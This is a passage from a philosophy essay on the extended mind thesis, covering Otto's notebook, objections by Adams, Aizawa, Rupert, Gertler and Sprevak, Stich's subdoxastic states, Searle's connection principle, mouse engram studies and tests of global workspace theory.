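Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment led content externalists to the same conclusion for a different reason. On their view, though, a belief can be entirely inside the body, as a sunburn is in the skin. The extended mind thesis concerns the vehicle, the physical state that carries the content. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the ink in Otto's notebook is part of his belief.

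Clark and Chalmers think their cases also have an advantage over Twin Earth. Oscar and his twin move identically, so it is unclear how the difference between H2O and XYZ could help explain their behavior. Otto and Twin Otto, by contrast, walk to different streets. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, objects that each man walks only after reading his notebook and forming an occurrent belief, which is presumably internal. If Twin Otto misread his own "51st" as "53rd", he would walk the same way as Otto. Gertler is right about this, but the same seems true of Inga, who walks to 53rd Street only after recalling the address from memory. If something that guides action only through an occurrent belief cannot itself be a belief, Inga had no standing belief either.

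The objection does help show when Twin Otto matters for local supervenience. Once the two men have read their notebooks, their brains differ, so local supervenience allows their beliefs to differ too. The case counts against local supervenience only if they already believed different things while the notebooks were closed and their bodies matched. That depends on whether an unread note can be a belief.

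### Four conditions on access

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's relation to his notebook. When the notebook would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can get information from it easily, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They are unsure whether this past acceptance is necessary, but consider the other three features crucial. They do not offer a strict definition, and they expect the notion of belief to apply less clearly as these features disappear.

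The conditions give different results for notebooks, libraries, phones and ordinary memories:

| | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic trust | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A library visited once a year | No | No | Often | Only for what the visitor has read and accepted |
| Phone numbers the owner saved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web pages reached by phone | Often | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
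| A known name that won't come to mind | No | Not at the moment | Yes, once recalled | Yes |

Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind even though he showers without it and can't read it in the dark. Clark and Chalmers point out that Inga does not lose her beliefs when she is asleep or drunk, so occasional interruptions in access don't disqualify the notebook. The library clearly fails because, although its books may be reliable, the visitor usually acts without consulting them and hasn't read most of them.

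Some information on a phone is a better candidate for being part of the owner's mind than the rest. In the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the mind*, Chalmers wrote that his iPhone had replaced part of his memory by storing numbers and addresses he would once have had to learn. These entries are much like Otto's notes. A web page the owner has never seen is easy to reach, but the owner hasn't previously endorsed its contents and, if careful, won't trust them automatically.

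Strict conditions on access have trouble with forgotten names. If a woman tries all afternoon to remember her first teacher's name and it comes to her at bedtime, we would ordinarily say that she knew it all along, even though she couldn't reach it when she wanted it and hadn't used it for years. Clark and Chalmers can reply that information needs to be available only in most relevant situations, and that a single failure is like Otto being unable to consult his notebook in the shower. But some memories always take effort. Farkas, in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis*, mentions working out the date of a first visit to a museum by recalling several later trips, and reciting four lines of a poem to get to the fifth. Clark and Chalmers themselves are reluctant to speak of belief when someone has to struggle for information and often fails, but that standard would exclude quite a lot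 of what people think they know.

If we loosen the conditions enough to include such memories, the internet is hard to exclude. Someone who needs two minutes to reconstruct a date could often have found it online in ten seconds. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people now fit this description. In a 2025 article, Clark extended the discussion to generative AI, arguing that building hybrid thinking systems from biological and non-biological resources is basic to human nature.

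Requiring past endorsement would exclude most of the internet, but also some ordinary memories. A man may be able to tell you that his neighbour's door is green even though he never thought about it until you asked. Clark and Chalmers mention beliefs acquired through subliminal perception or memory tampering as possible exceptions. They also note that the condition would make having a belief depend partly on a person's history. A Swampman-like replica of Otto, notebook included, would never have endorsed the entries, so they would not be his beliefs. Clark and Chalmers suggest that one could drop the condition for this reason, but then little would stop any trusted and easily available source from counting as part of the mind.

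### Connection and role

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object to the whole approach with a joke about a pencil that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that an object is part of a thinking process because it interacts closely with one. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* they add that extended mind theorists neglect "the mark of the cognitive", meaning whatever distinguishes thinking from other processes. They think that human thinking takes place in the head as a matter of fact, not by definition.

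Clark replies that it is almost unintelligible to ask whether a part of a thinking system is itself "cognitive" (quoted in the philosophy blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, 2010). No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 any more than a pencil does. This answers the joke about the pencil, but it doesn't show that the pencil is part of the system. Oxygen-rich blood also interacts constantly with the brain and makes thinking possible, but few people would call it part of anyone's beliefs.

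Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notes are beliefs because they guide what he does in the same way as Inga's memories guide her, not merely because he interacts with them. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, though they think the accusation raises a good question about when thinking is spread across a closely connected system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its activity means. A mathematician working on paper might meet this condition, but the pencil alone would not.

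The dispute is then about whether Otto's notes do the job of memories. Robert Rupert argues in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) that they do not, because human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as a very limited short-term store and regular patterns of forgetting. A psychologist who studied "memory" in both Inga's brain and Otto's notebook might find few laws that applied to both. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, adds that biological memory, unlike a notebook entry, reconstructs the past and regulates what we accept.

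Bartlett, in *Whither internalism?*, replies that we shouldn't demand an exact match. Some savants' memories seem to work very differently from other people's, but we still say that they remember. If an electronic implant let someone retain far more than usual, that would be no reason to deny that the person remembered the information. According to Boghitoi (2015), Clark thinks the parity principle, which is meant to remove a prejudice about location, is commonly misread as requiring inner and outer processes to work identically.

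A more awkward difference is in how beliefs affect one another. When Inga learns that the museum has moved, she may also revise her beliefs about where its café is and how far she has to walk. Otto has to cross out the old address and then look for other entries that need correcting. Defenders can reply that Otto could use an electronic organiser that updates related entries. They can also point out that ordinary minds sometimes fail to connect beliefs. Farkas's example is someone who knows that she has a dentist's appointment on Wednesday afternoon and plans to attend a lecture then, but has never noticed the conflict.

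These replies show that no single difference disqualifies Otto's notes as beliefs, since each difference is also found in some acknowledged belief. They are less effective against all the differences together. Whether the notes are similar enough depends on how finely we describe the role of a belief, and Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, thinks that arguments from parity either reach a deadlock at this point or count too many things as part of the mind. Rupert's finer description is useful for explaining how people learn and forget, and the coarser one for explaining why Otto walked to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers make a good case that the coarser description is useful, but this doesn't show that it captures what a belief really is.

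### Borrowed meaning

Another objection, also associated with Adams and Aizawa, is that a mental state must have meaning of its own, and notes have only borrowed meaning. The marks "53rd Street" stand for a place because English speakers use them that way. A memory in Inga's brain doesn't seem to need anybody to interpret it.

Clark answers that people sometimes think with conventional symbols in their heads. Someone might solve a logic problem by picturing two overlapping circles, which represent sets only by convention, and Inga may say the words "53rd Street" to herself as she walks. So something can take part in thought even if its meaning comes from convention. Adams and Aizawa can still insist that Inga's understanding of the words depends on states in her brain that have meaning of their own, but the same is true of Otto. The claim is that Otto has beliefs partly in virtue of what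 is written in his notebook. The objection would be decisive if the claim were instead that the notebook has a mind of its own.

### What a state does and where it is

Farkas believes that people in this debate have confused two different claims, only one of which should worry anybody. The harmless claim is that part of the physical basis of a person's thinking could be outside her body. Farkas illustrates it with Clark's example of Diva, which builds on a real experiment. Researchers damaged a neuron in a California spiny lobster and restored the animal's chewing rhythm with a silicon circuit. Clark imagines that Diva loses the ability to do division after a minor brain injury and that a similar circuit, placed outside her head, fully restores it.

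Farkas doubts that this would upset any important theory of the mind. Even Descartes, who thought of the human body as a kind of machine, could have accepted a replacement part that stuck out of it. Diva would know her own thoughts as well as before, and they would explain her actions just as well. What works for chewing might not work for thinking, and the doubts Cao and Seth raise about silicon neurons apply here too. But those doubts concern what the part is made of, so they would be just as serious if the circuit were inside Diva's skull.

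Otto's situation is different because he has to look up the address and see it on a page, whereas Inga simply remembers it. According to Farkas, anyone who says that Otto has the belief is making the radical claim that a state can be a belief even if it affects a person's conscious life and actions in an unusual way. The notebook's location is irrelevant to this. Farkas imagines that Otto instead asks an immaterial spirit, which speaks the answers to him. People who deny that the notebook contains his beliefs would also deny that the spirit does, although the spirit isn't outside his body in any ordinary sense.

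The distinction is also a problem for Clark, who accepts Diva's case but doubts that the machinery of consciousness extends beyond the brain. Farkas points out that mental arithmetic is normally conscious. She adds the case of Hera, who loses her hearing through brain damage and regains it through an external circuit. If Diva's circuit is part of her thinking, Hera's should be part of what produces her experience of sound. The radical claim, by contrast, does not apply to experiences, because Hera's circuit either restores her experience or doesn't, whereas we can argue about whether Otto's note is close enough to a belief.

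Farkas's distinction shows that the access conditions are about the role information plays for a person. Putting the notebook inside Otto's skull wouldn't make it more of a memory if he still had to look things up in it. Diva's case doesn't need the conditions, because her circuit replaces a piece of her brain.

### How far the mind would spread

The radical claim seems to imply that people know things they don't. Farkas describes Lotte, who downloads a 37-volume history of Europe to an electronic reader she always carries. She trusts it completely and searches it whenever a question about English history comes up. By the standards of access and trust she would be an expert, although she has learned almost nothing. Lotte then enrols in philosophy and passes her exams by repeating what a consultant tells her over a radio link. She understands the answers. When her professor complains, she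 replies that she had no outside help, because the consultant's knowledge is part of her own mind.

Critics call this result "cognitive bloat". Clark and Chalmers could exclude the history books by requiring past endorsement, since Lotte never read them, but that would also exclude some ordinary memories. The consultant is harder for them to exclude, because they say that a secretary, a collaborator or an unusually dependent spouse could store some of another person's beliefs.

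In 2009 Mark Sprevak argued that the problem comes from functionalism, the theory that a mental state's kind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. Drayson (2010) sets out his argument in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*. One attraction of functionalism is that it allows Martians to have beliefs even if their bodies are nothing like ours. Sprevak imagines a Martian that stores its memories as ink marks inside its head and makes new marks whenever it learns something. If we describe the role of belief loosely enough to include this Martian, he argues, we must also include Otto, whose ink marks do the same job in his pocket. So functionalism implies that some people actually have extended minds, not just that extended minds are possible.

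Sprevak then considers a computer program that can calculate dates in the Mayan calendar for the next 5,000 years. It is on his desktop computer, but he has never run it, has never wondered about the Mayan calendar and doesn't know it is there. We can imagine a Martian born with the same program in its head, as an accidental product of its genes, who has never used it and doesn't know about it either. Sprevak thinks that a functionalist must count the Martian's program as one of its mental processes. By the parity principle, the program on Sprevak's computer would then be one of Sprevak's mental processes. He finds this absurd and concludes that functionalism is false.

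He also argues that Clark and Chalmers can't answer this objection by appealing to their access conditions, because some brain processes don't meet them. The visual system uses information about eye position that we can't access directly, and we don't automatically believe whatever we imagine. Drayson replies that Clark and Chalmers offered the conditions as features of standing beliefs, not of everything mental, so it doesn't matter that vision and imagination lack them. She admits that a defender would still have a lot of work to do, finding a suitable set of conditions for every other kind of mental state.

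Another reply, which Drayson takes from Wheeler, is that a process isn't mental just because it happens inside a Martian's head. Some processes in our own brains only regulate breathing or digestion. We would be more inclined to count the calendar program as mental if the Martian could use its results in planning and conversation. But the more closely the program is tied to the rest of the Martian's thinking, the less it resembles a forgotten file on a desktop computer, and parity applies only to things that do the same job. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* suggests a related reply. The Martian's ink marks can be beliefs because of their links to other Martian states, while a human notebook may not be linked to consciousness, deliberate judgement and other human states in the way a belief must be.

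These replies seem to work against the calendar program. We probably wouldn't say that even the Martian knows dates it has never worked out just because it has a program, unknown to it, that could calculate them. But the ink-mark Martian is still as much of a problem for anyone who accepts the Martian's beliefs and rejects Otto's. They have to find a difference other than location. Otto and the Martian may well differ in how smoothly they retrieve and update what they have stored, but we could make Otto's notebook more convenient until that difference was very small. Drayson points out that functionalists who leave the details of mental roles to human psychology needn't consider Martians at all, and can describe those roles as finely as the science requires.

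### Knowing what one believes

It is widely held that each of us knows our own mental states in a way that nobody else can. Gertler objects that we would lose this special access if our minds extended into outside objects. Suppose Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The brothers share one notebook, and each trusts everything in it. If the notebook contains Otto's beliefs, it contains Ingo's too, so the brothers share a single belief about the museum rather than having two matching ones. Ingo can then find out what Otto believes exactly as Otto does, by reading the notebook.

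One reply is that Otto only needs to read the notebook to know what he believes, whereas Ingo must also know that Otto relies on it. Gertler answers that Otto relies on the same assumption without noticing. If someone replaced his notebook for an hour with a copy that had one address changed, Otto would read the copy and be wrong about what he had believed. A defender could respond that a surgeon who briefly altered Inga's memory would mislead her in the same way. That comparison is fair, but it is still odd that anyone could read Otto's beliefs over his shoulder.

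Gertler supports this point with the example of Elsa, whose occurrent beliefs are all controlled by a demon. The demon is always active, Elsa receives its messages without effort, and she can't help accepting them. She also gave it permission in advance, when she mistook it for a virtuous being. The demon would therefore be part of her mind under the access conditions. But when Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she seems to be wondering about exactly this sort of demon.

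Gertler accepts that Otto's notes are on a par with standing beliefs, but thinks that only occurrent states are mental in the sense that matters for what a person is. On her view, the notebook falls outside the mind, and so does most of what Inga has stored in her brain. Clark and Chalmers had rejected this option because it would reduce the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states" with little to hold it together over time. Gertler answers that the states belong together because they come from one continuous organism, as cars can belong together because they come from one factory, even though the factory isn't itself a car.

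This position is consistent, but it excludes the notebook by implying that someone in dreamless sleep has no beliefs in the full sense, which is a serious drawback. Farkas adds that it doesn't solve the problem of Lotte, who could agree that her philosophical knowledge isn't part of her mind and still insist that it is hers. We would have to explain why learning stored in a historian's brain belongs to the historian in a way that a file on Lotte's reader does not belong to her.

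### Restating internalism

Internalists usually say that a person's mental states supervene on what is inside that person's body. Bartlett advises them to drop this formulation because they adopted it while arguing against content externalism and hadn't considered that the machinery of the mind might extend past the skin.

Bartlett's argument begins with a story by Daniel Dennett, who imagines that his brain is in a laboratory in Houston while his body, which it controls by radio, is underground in Tulsa. This shouldn't trouble an internalist, since Dennett's mind still depends on his nervous system in the usual way. Now suppose that surgeons remove only a small part of your brain, which stores some of your memories and stays in contact with the rest by radio, and that this part later decays and an electronic unit takes over its work. Bartlett sees no point at which an internalist should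 start to object, and he thinks that the electronic unit differs from Otto's notebook only in ways that don't matter to internalism. He concludes that internalism can accommodate Otto's notes if they are beliefs, without claiming that they are.

Borrowing a phrase from Joseph Levine, Bartlett suggests replacing the old formula with the claim that a person's mental states at a given time supervene on the causal basis of that person's mind at that time. The causal basis is the physical structure whose internal states function as mental states. It is normally the brain, but it would include the notebook if Otto's notes are beliefs. The old formula would also allow for this if anything that contains Otto's beliefs must be part of Otto, but Bartlett replies that this is not obvious. Robert Wilson, for example, holds that a person's mind can extend beyond the skin although the person doesn't.

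The new formula still needs an account of which structures play a role in the mind, as Bartlett acknowledges. Without one, an internalist could protect the claim from any counterexample by enlarging the causal basis. But the new formula separates two disputes that the old one combined. Twin Earth is a problem for both versions, because Oscar and his twin could have matching brains and notebooks and still think about different liquids. Twin Otto is a problem only for the claim about bodies, because his notebook differs from Otto's, so the two men don't match in everything that carries their beliefs.

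## Access as a test of which brain processes are mental

Otto's notebook is a candidate for being part of his mind because he has access to what is written in it. The same standard might exclude some of his brain's processes. His brain stores rules of English grammar that he can't state, and it measures tiny differences between the images in his two eyes without his noticing. These processes carry information and affect what he says and does, so they seem closer to thinking than digestion is. But if a state must be accessible to be mental, they may not be part of his mind.

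### What a person thinks and what parts of the brain do

Philosophers distinguish the personal level, where we describe what someone believes, wants or feels, from the subpersonal level, where we describe what parts of the nervous system do. When a woman sees that a cup is within reach, cells in her visual cortex respond to edges and shading, but none of them sees a cup. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, puts the contents of mental states at the personal level and their vehicles at the subpersonal level.

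Hurley warns against assuming that a vehicle must share the properties of its content. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann, so thoughts seem to have parts that we can rearrange like words. Some philosophers conclude that a real thinker's brain states must have a sentence-like structure. Hurley imagines Mycroft, who rarely leaves his armchair and whose brain states have this structure because a Martian philosopher programmed them. Marlowe's brain is a network without this structure, but he learned to speak and reason by growing up among other people, and he still talks to them. Hurley thinks Marlowe has the better claim to be a genuine thinker. If she is right, we can't tell whether someone is thinking just by checking whether parts of the brain resemble parts of a thought.

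The distinction does not tell us which brain states belong to a person's mind, because beliefs also have subpersonal vehicles. Inga's brain stores both the museum's address and the grammatical rules she follows. We still need a reason to say that she believes the address but not the rules.

### Information without belief

Stich (1978) proposed such a reason in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. He uses "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. Grammar is one of his examples. After seeing a few samples, people with no training can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, but they can't say how. Stich finds it plausible that they rely on stored information about their language.

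In another example, Béla Julesz showed each eye a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, viewers saw that section float in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers were aware only of the depth.

Stich thinks beliefs have two features that these states lack. One is access. If someone asks you about something you believe, you can normally say that you believe it, and you become aware of believing it. The other is inferential integration. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist believes that English has a certain rule, and also believes that Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken if English has that rule. She will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Someone whose brain merely stores the rule won't draw this conclusion,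 even if he also believes that the rule would refute Chomsky.

The two features are harder to separate in an experiment by the psychologist Eckhard Hess. He showed men two nearly identical photographs of a face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, so they didn't completely lack access. Stich suggests that the question would have led them to form a new belief, rather than reminded them of one they already had, because the information had been isolated. A man who noticed that the earlobes were also larger would not have concluded that several features were enlarged.

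Gilbert Harman argued for a much broader notion of belief. He thought that we infer how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that this inference begins with the stimulation of the retina. Since he also held that inference starts from beliefs, he concluded that retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He also points out that Harman can't say what these supposed beliefs are about. Most people know nothing about their retinas, and Harman had to suggest that the content might be impossible to put into words. Stich's position is stronger, because even if we called retinal stimulations "beliefs", we would need a new word for the states that people can report and reason from.

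*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a post on the Brains blog with the same title as Stich's paper, considers what would happen if a state had access without integration. Suppose you could become aware of a grammatical rule and would sincerely judge that it holds, but you never used it to draw conclusions about Chomsky. It would be odd to say either that you don't believe the rule at all or that you believe it in the ordinary way. Stich suspected that some common mechanism explains why access and integration usually occur together, but he did not know what it was.

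Stich calls subdoxastic states psychological, so on his view a state that a person cannot access may still be mental, though the lack of access counts against its being a belief. Otto can read his notes, report them and reason from them, but he can do none of this with the rules of his own grammar. By Stich's standard, his notebook therefore resembles a store of beliefs more closely than the part of his brain that holds those rules does.

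### The connection principle

In 1990 John Searle proposed a stricter test, the connection principle, under which an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. A resentment someone has not yet admitted to can pass this test. But Searle thought many of the rules that linguists and psychologists attribute to people could never become conscious. He concluded that these rules are not unconscious thoughts and that only neurons are at work.

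Searle's argument begins with the fact that we always think of things in a particular way, which he called "aspectual shape". A man who knows no chemistry may want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same stuff. Searle held that nothing about an unconscious brain state, considered apart from its potential to become conscious, could make it a desire for water rather than for H2O. A cognitive scientist can reply that the difference depends on how the brain encodes the desire. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle gives no positive account of why consciousness should matter here. They say his argument is only that he can't think of anything else that could make this difference.

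Ned Block objected that the principle does not exclude the states Searle wanted to exclude. His example is a rule of pronunciation. In many English accents, people sound the "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". Roughly, they leave it out when the word comes from a verb that ends in "ng". They can't have memorised a list of words, because they apply the rule to words they have never heard. If you tell them that "to bling" means to look under tables and ask what to call someone who does this, they say "blinger" without sounding the "g". Hardly anyone is aware of following this rule, so it looks like the kind of state that Searle denies is mental.

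But Searle had allowed that people might want water even if some blockage always kept them from becoming aware of it. According to Block, Searle could count this as a real desire only because the same brain state gives the rest of us a conscious desire for water. Block then imagines people who have the same brain state as we do when we say "singer", but who are aware of applying the rule. Compared with them, we are like the people with the blockage. By Searle's own reasoning, our use of the rule is mental too, and something blocks our awareness of it. Block could tell a similar story about any unconscious process, so the principle would not exclude any of them from the mental.

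Searle could answer that only actual people count, and that no actual person is aware of applying the rule. But then, if a child who was aware of it were born tomorrow, the rule would become part of everyone else's mind, although nothing in their brains had changed. That is hard to believe, and it would make the mind depend on the outside world in a way even Putnam and Burge never proposed.

A helpful meaning of "in principle" is hard to find. Fodor and Lepore think that if it means only that we can imagine the state being conscious, no cognitive scientist need disagree. They imagine a pill that makes all the mental processes involved in language available to introspection. The pill would not show that linguists' theories were wrong. It is also not enough that someone could have a conscious thought with the same content, because linguists consciously think about grammatical rules every day.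 To conflict with cognitive science, the principle has to require that the particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious, given the laws of nature.

Fodor and Lepore doubt that this is always true. They think the kind of mental state you are in depends partly on its effects, and becoming conscious can change those effects a great deal. Suppose a word is on the tip of your tongue. You can't say it, but your guesses tend to have the right first letter and the right number of syllables. On one theory, the brain's representation of the word is active, but not enough to become conscious. Once its activity passes a threshold, you can say the word and use it as you like. Your states before and after may differ so much that the later one is a new state rather than the earlier one made conscious. Fodor and Lepore compare them to a whisper and a shout with the same content, since it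 is doubtful that a particular whisper could have been a shout.

They admit that this is a technical objection, and Searle could perhaps avoid it by rewording the principle. Block's objection is more serious because it applies to any version that counts hidden desires as mental on the ground that similar brain states are conscious in someone else. Searle's test needs a limit on how much we may change a brain when asking what could become conscious in it. Surgeons could in principle connect the part of the brain that regulates blood pressure to the part that controls speech, so without a limit the test would count blood pressure regulation as mental too.

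### A lost memory recovered with light

An experiment on mice raises this problem for memory. According to Knight, in *Researchers find lost memories*, neuroscientists have long debated whether amnesia destroys memories or only prevents people from reaching them. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues investigated this by marking a memory's engram, the cells that store it. In these mice, cells that were active during learning made a light-sensitive protein, so the researchers could later switch those cells on by shining blue light into the brain. The marked cells were in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus.

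The researchers gave the mice electric shocks in one chamber. Immediately afterwards they injected some with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, and others with salt water. When the mice returned to the chamber the next day, the mice given salt water froze in fear, but the drugged mice froze much less. A day later, the researchers put all the mice in a different chamber and switched the blue light on and off. Neither group froze with the light off, but both froze equally with it on. The following day, the drugged mice still showed amnesia when they returned to the original chamber.

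The light alone did not frighten the mice, since those that had visited the chamber without being shocked did not freeze when the researchers activated their marked cells. In another version, the researchers kept mice from forming the memory properly by disrupting a later stage of the hippocampus during the shocks, and the light did not bring it back.

The cells also seemed to still represent a particular place. In another experiment, the researchers marked the cells while mice explored a chamber without shocks, then gave some of the mice the amnesia drug. Later they shocked the mice while using light to activate these cells. Afterwards, both the drugged and undrugged mice froze in the chamber they had explored but not in a different one.

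Ryan and his colleagues also found a physical difference that could explain the amnesia. In the mice that could remember, signals from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex had a stronger effect on the marked cells than on other cells, and the marked cells had more of the tiny spines on which synapses form. In the drugged mice, the marked cells showed neither difference. But in both groups, the marked cells were preferentially connected to marked cells in the next part of the hippocampus. The researchers therefore proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses help ordinary cues reach it. Ryan's *Where is the engram* suggests more generally that changes in synaptic strength make memories more or less accessible without erasing them. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017), in *Silent memory engrams*, continued this work on memories that light can bring back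 despite the amnesia.

Freezing is only a sign of fear, and nobody knows whether the mice consciously recalled the shocks. The drug also does not reproduce the damage done by a stroke or Alzheimer's disease, so the idea that patients' lost memories survive in the same way is still a guess. But the experiment is good evidence that a brain can retain information about a particular event when the usual reminders no longer bring it back.

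If storing the right information in the brain is enough, the memory of the chamber was part of the mouse's mind before the light came on, and the mouse had lost only the ability to use it. By Searle's test, the memory counts if it could in principle have become conscious, so the answer depends on whether "in principle" allows for genetically modified cells and a light in the brain. Stich says that we might count an inaccessible state as a belief if some mechanism were actively blocking access to it. The drug instead prevented the synapses that would have provided access from staying strong. The memory was also isolated from whatever else the mouse knew, which makes it more like a subdoxastic state.

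Clark and Chalmers's conditions on standing beliefs also count against the drugged mouse's memory, because the mouse could not get the information when it was relevant. If someone locked Otto's notebook in a safe and threw away the key, we would hardly say that Otto still believed everything written in it. By the parity principle, we should say the same about a memory that is stored in the brain but cannot be retrieved. Gertler's view also excludes the mouse's memory, because it excludes any memory that is not currently in mind.

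It seems most accurate to say that the drugged mouse still had a trace of the shocks but did not then know that the chamber was dangerous, because knowing something normally involves being able to use it. We could still call the trace "mental" because of how it arose and what it could do with a little help, much as we might call a disconnected telephone a telephone.

### The global workspace

These cases concern knowledge and memory, but global workspace theory also uses access to explain consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2026) explains in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* that much of the mind's work takes place in specialised processes that are largely isolated from one another, such as those that turn sounds into words or guide the fingers on a keyboard. Some information, however, becomes available to many of these processes at once. When Schwitzgebel recalls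 the name of the ancient Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, he can say it, type it, picture the man or use the name in an argument. According to the theory, a representation is conscious if and only if the brain makes it widely available in this way. An unconscious representation can therefore become conscious because other systems have begun to receive it, without moving to a separate place called the "workspace".

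In Stanislas Dehaene's version, now the dominant one, entry to the workspace is all-or-nothing. Sufficiently strong activity "ignites", spreading suddenly across a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees. Some visual illusions support his view. People say that one object looks smaller than another of the same size, but they open their fingers equally wide when reaching for each. Information about the true size is available to the hand but not to speech. If access comes in degrees and consciousness is access, some states may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious.

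Schwitzgebel doubts that everything conscious is in the workspace. You may have been feeling your shoes on your feet for the past hour without paying attention to them. You can't easily tell, because checking might create the feeling, just as opening a refrigerator turns on its light. He also doubts that everything in the workspace is conscious. A speaker's wish to impress her colleagues may affect her words, gestures and mood throughout a talk without being constantly in her mind. A defender could add that workspace contents must also be available to introspection, but Schwitzgebel thinks this would make it a different theory. He also notes that the simplest version of the theory makes consciousness surprisingly easy to build, since engineers would only have to connect a self-driving car's sensors, controls and memory through a central hub.

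### Experience without access

Block thinks the theory conflates two meanings of the word "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if it has phenomenal character, and access conscious if the person has access to its content. A theory of how information becomes widely available explains access consciousness, but it explains phenomenal consciousness only if the two always occur together.

Block gives several reasons to doubt that a brain process must be available for reasoning or report to be conscious. A driver may arrive at work unable to remember any of the journey. Perhaps none of her decisions was available for reasoning or report, but it doesn't follow that she had no experience of seeing red lights. In one experiment, people listened to a different programme in each ear and paid attention to only one. They could report little about the other, such as whether the speaker was male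 or female, yet its meaning affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they were following. Block asks how anyone could know that they had no experience of understanding it. One part of the mind might have experiences that are unavailable to the parts responsible for speech, a possibility that also arises when surgeons divide the brain.

Even if phenomenal and access consciousness always occurred together, we could still ask which explains the other. We might be able to report pains because they hurt, or they might hurt because the brain has made them available for report.

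Block's distinction is hard to test because experiments usually depend on reports, which require access. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that researchers have good evidence for separating access from other processes, but not for a second kind of consciousness that can occur without it. They object that no measurement could establish that this second kind exists. This is a good reason to be cautious about claims that people have experiences they can't report, but a weaker reason to deny that such experiences exist, since something can exist even if nobody can measure it. They also accept that a successful theory of access would not directly address phenomenal consciousness.

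### A test of two theories

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested the workspace theory against integrated information theory, which takes consciousness to be a network's ability to influence itself. On integrated information theory, being available for report is not what makes a state conscious, and its supporters expect the relevant network to lie mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions and agreed in advance what would count as failure, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

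The experiment had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and measured the magnetic fields of another 102 participants' brains. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which faced in different directions and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The participants looked out for a few target pictures, so the researchers could examine responses to other pictures that people saw but did not need to act on.

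| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Prefrontal activity showed what category a picture belonged to, but little or nothing about its orientation | Activity at the back of the brain showed both category and orientation |
| How does it last? | The predicted second burst of prefrontal activity, when a picture disappeared, did not occur | Some activity lasted as long as the picture, but information about orientation did not |
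| How are areas connected? | The planned measure did not support the theory, though an exploratory one did | The predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain did not occur |

The missing second burst was the most serious failure for the workspace theory. When a picture disappears, people are aware of the change, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, though electrodes in visual areas detected responses to the disappearance. For integrated information theory, the most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony between early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects. The electrode data are weaker evidence for this failure, because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasise the other two predictions, which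 they think the results confirmed.

The findings on orientation bear most directly on access. Participants could see which way a face was pointing. A computer program using recordings from electrodes inside the skull could identify the direction about 95 percent of the time from activity at the back of the brain, but not from prefrontal activity. This is a problem for the view that the prefrontal cortex has to broadcast everything we consciously see. Block could say that the participants experienced more than their brains broadcast. Defenders of the workspace could reply that the information spreads through other areas, or that the recordings missed it. The participants could presumably have reported the direction if asked, so they may have had access to it even without the predicted prefrontal signal.

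Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the theories' predictions about where and when certain activity occurs, not the central ideas of either theory. Every picture was easy to see, so the experiment also didn't compare a conscious representation with an unconscious one. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that several theories share the predictions that failed, which makes it hard to tell which theory the results weaken most. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan further tests in monkeys and mice. The 2025 results therefore cast doubt on some proposals about how the brain provides access, but they don't show whether consciousness is a kind of access.

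### Access depends on wiring

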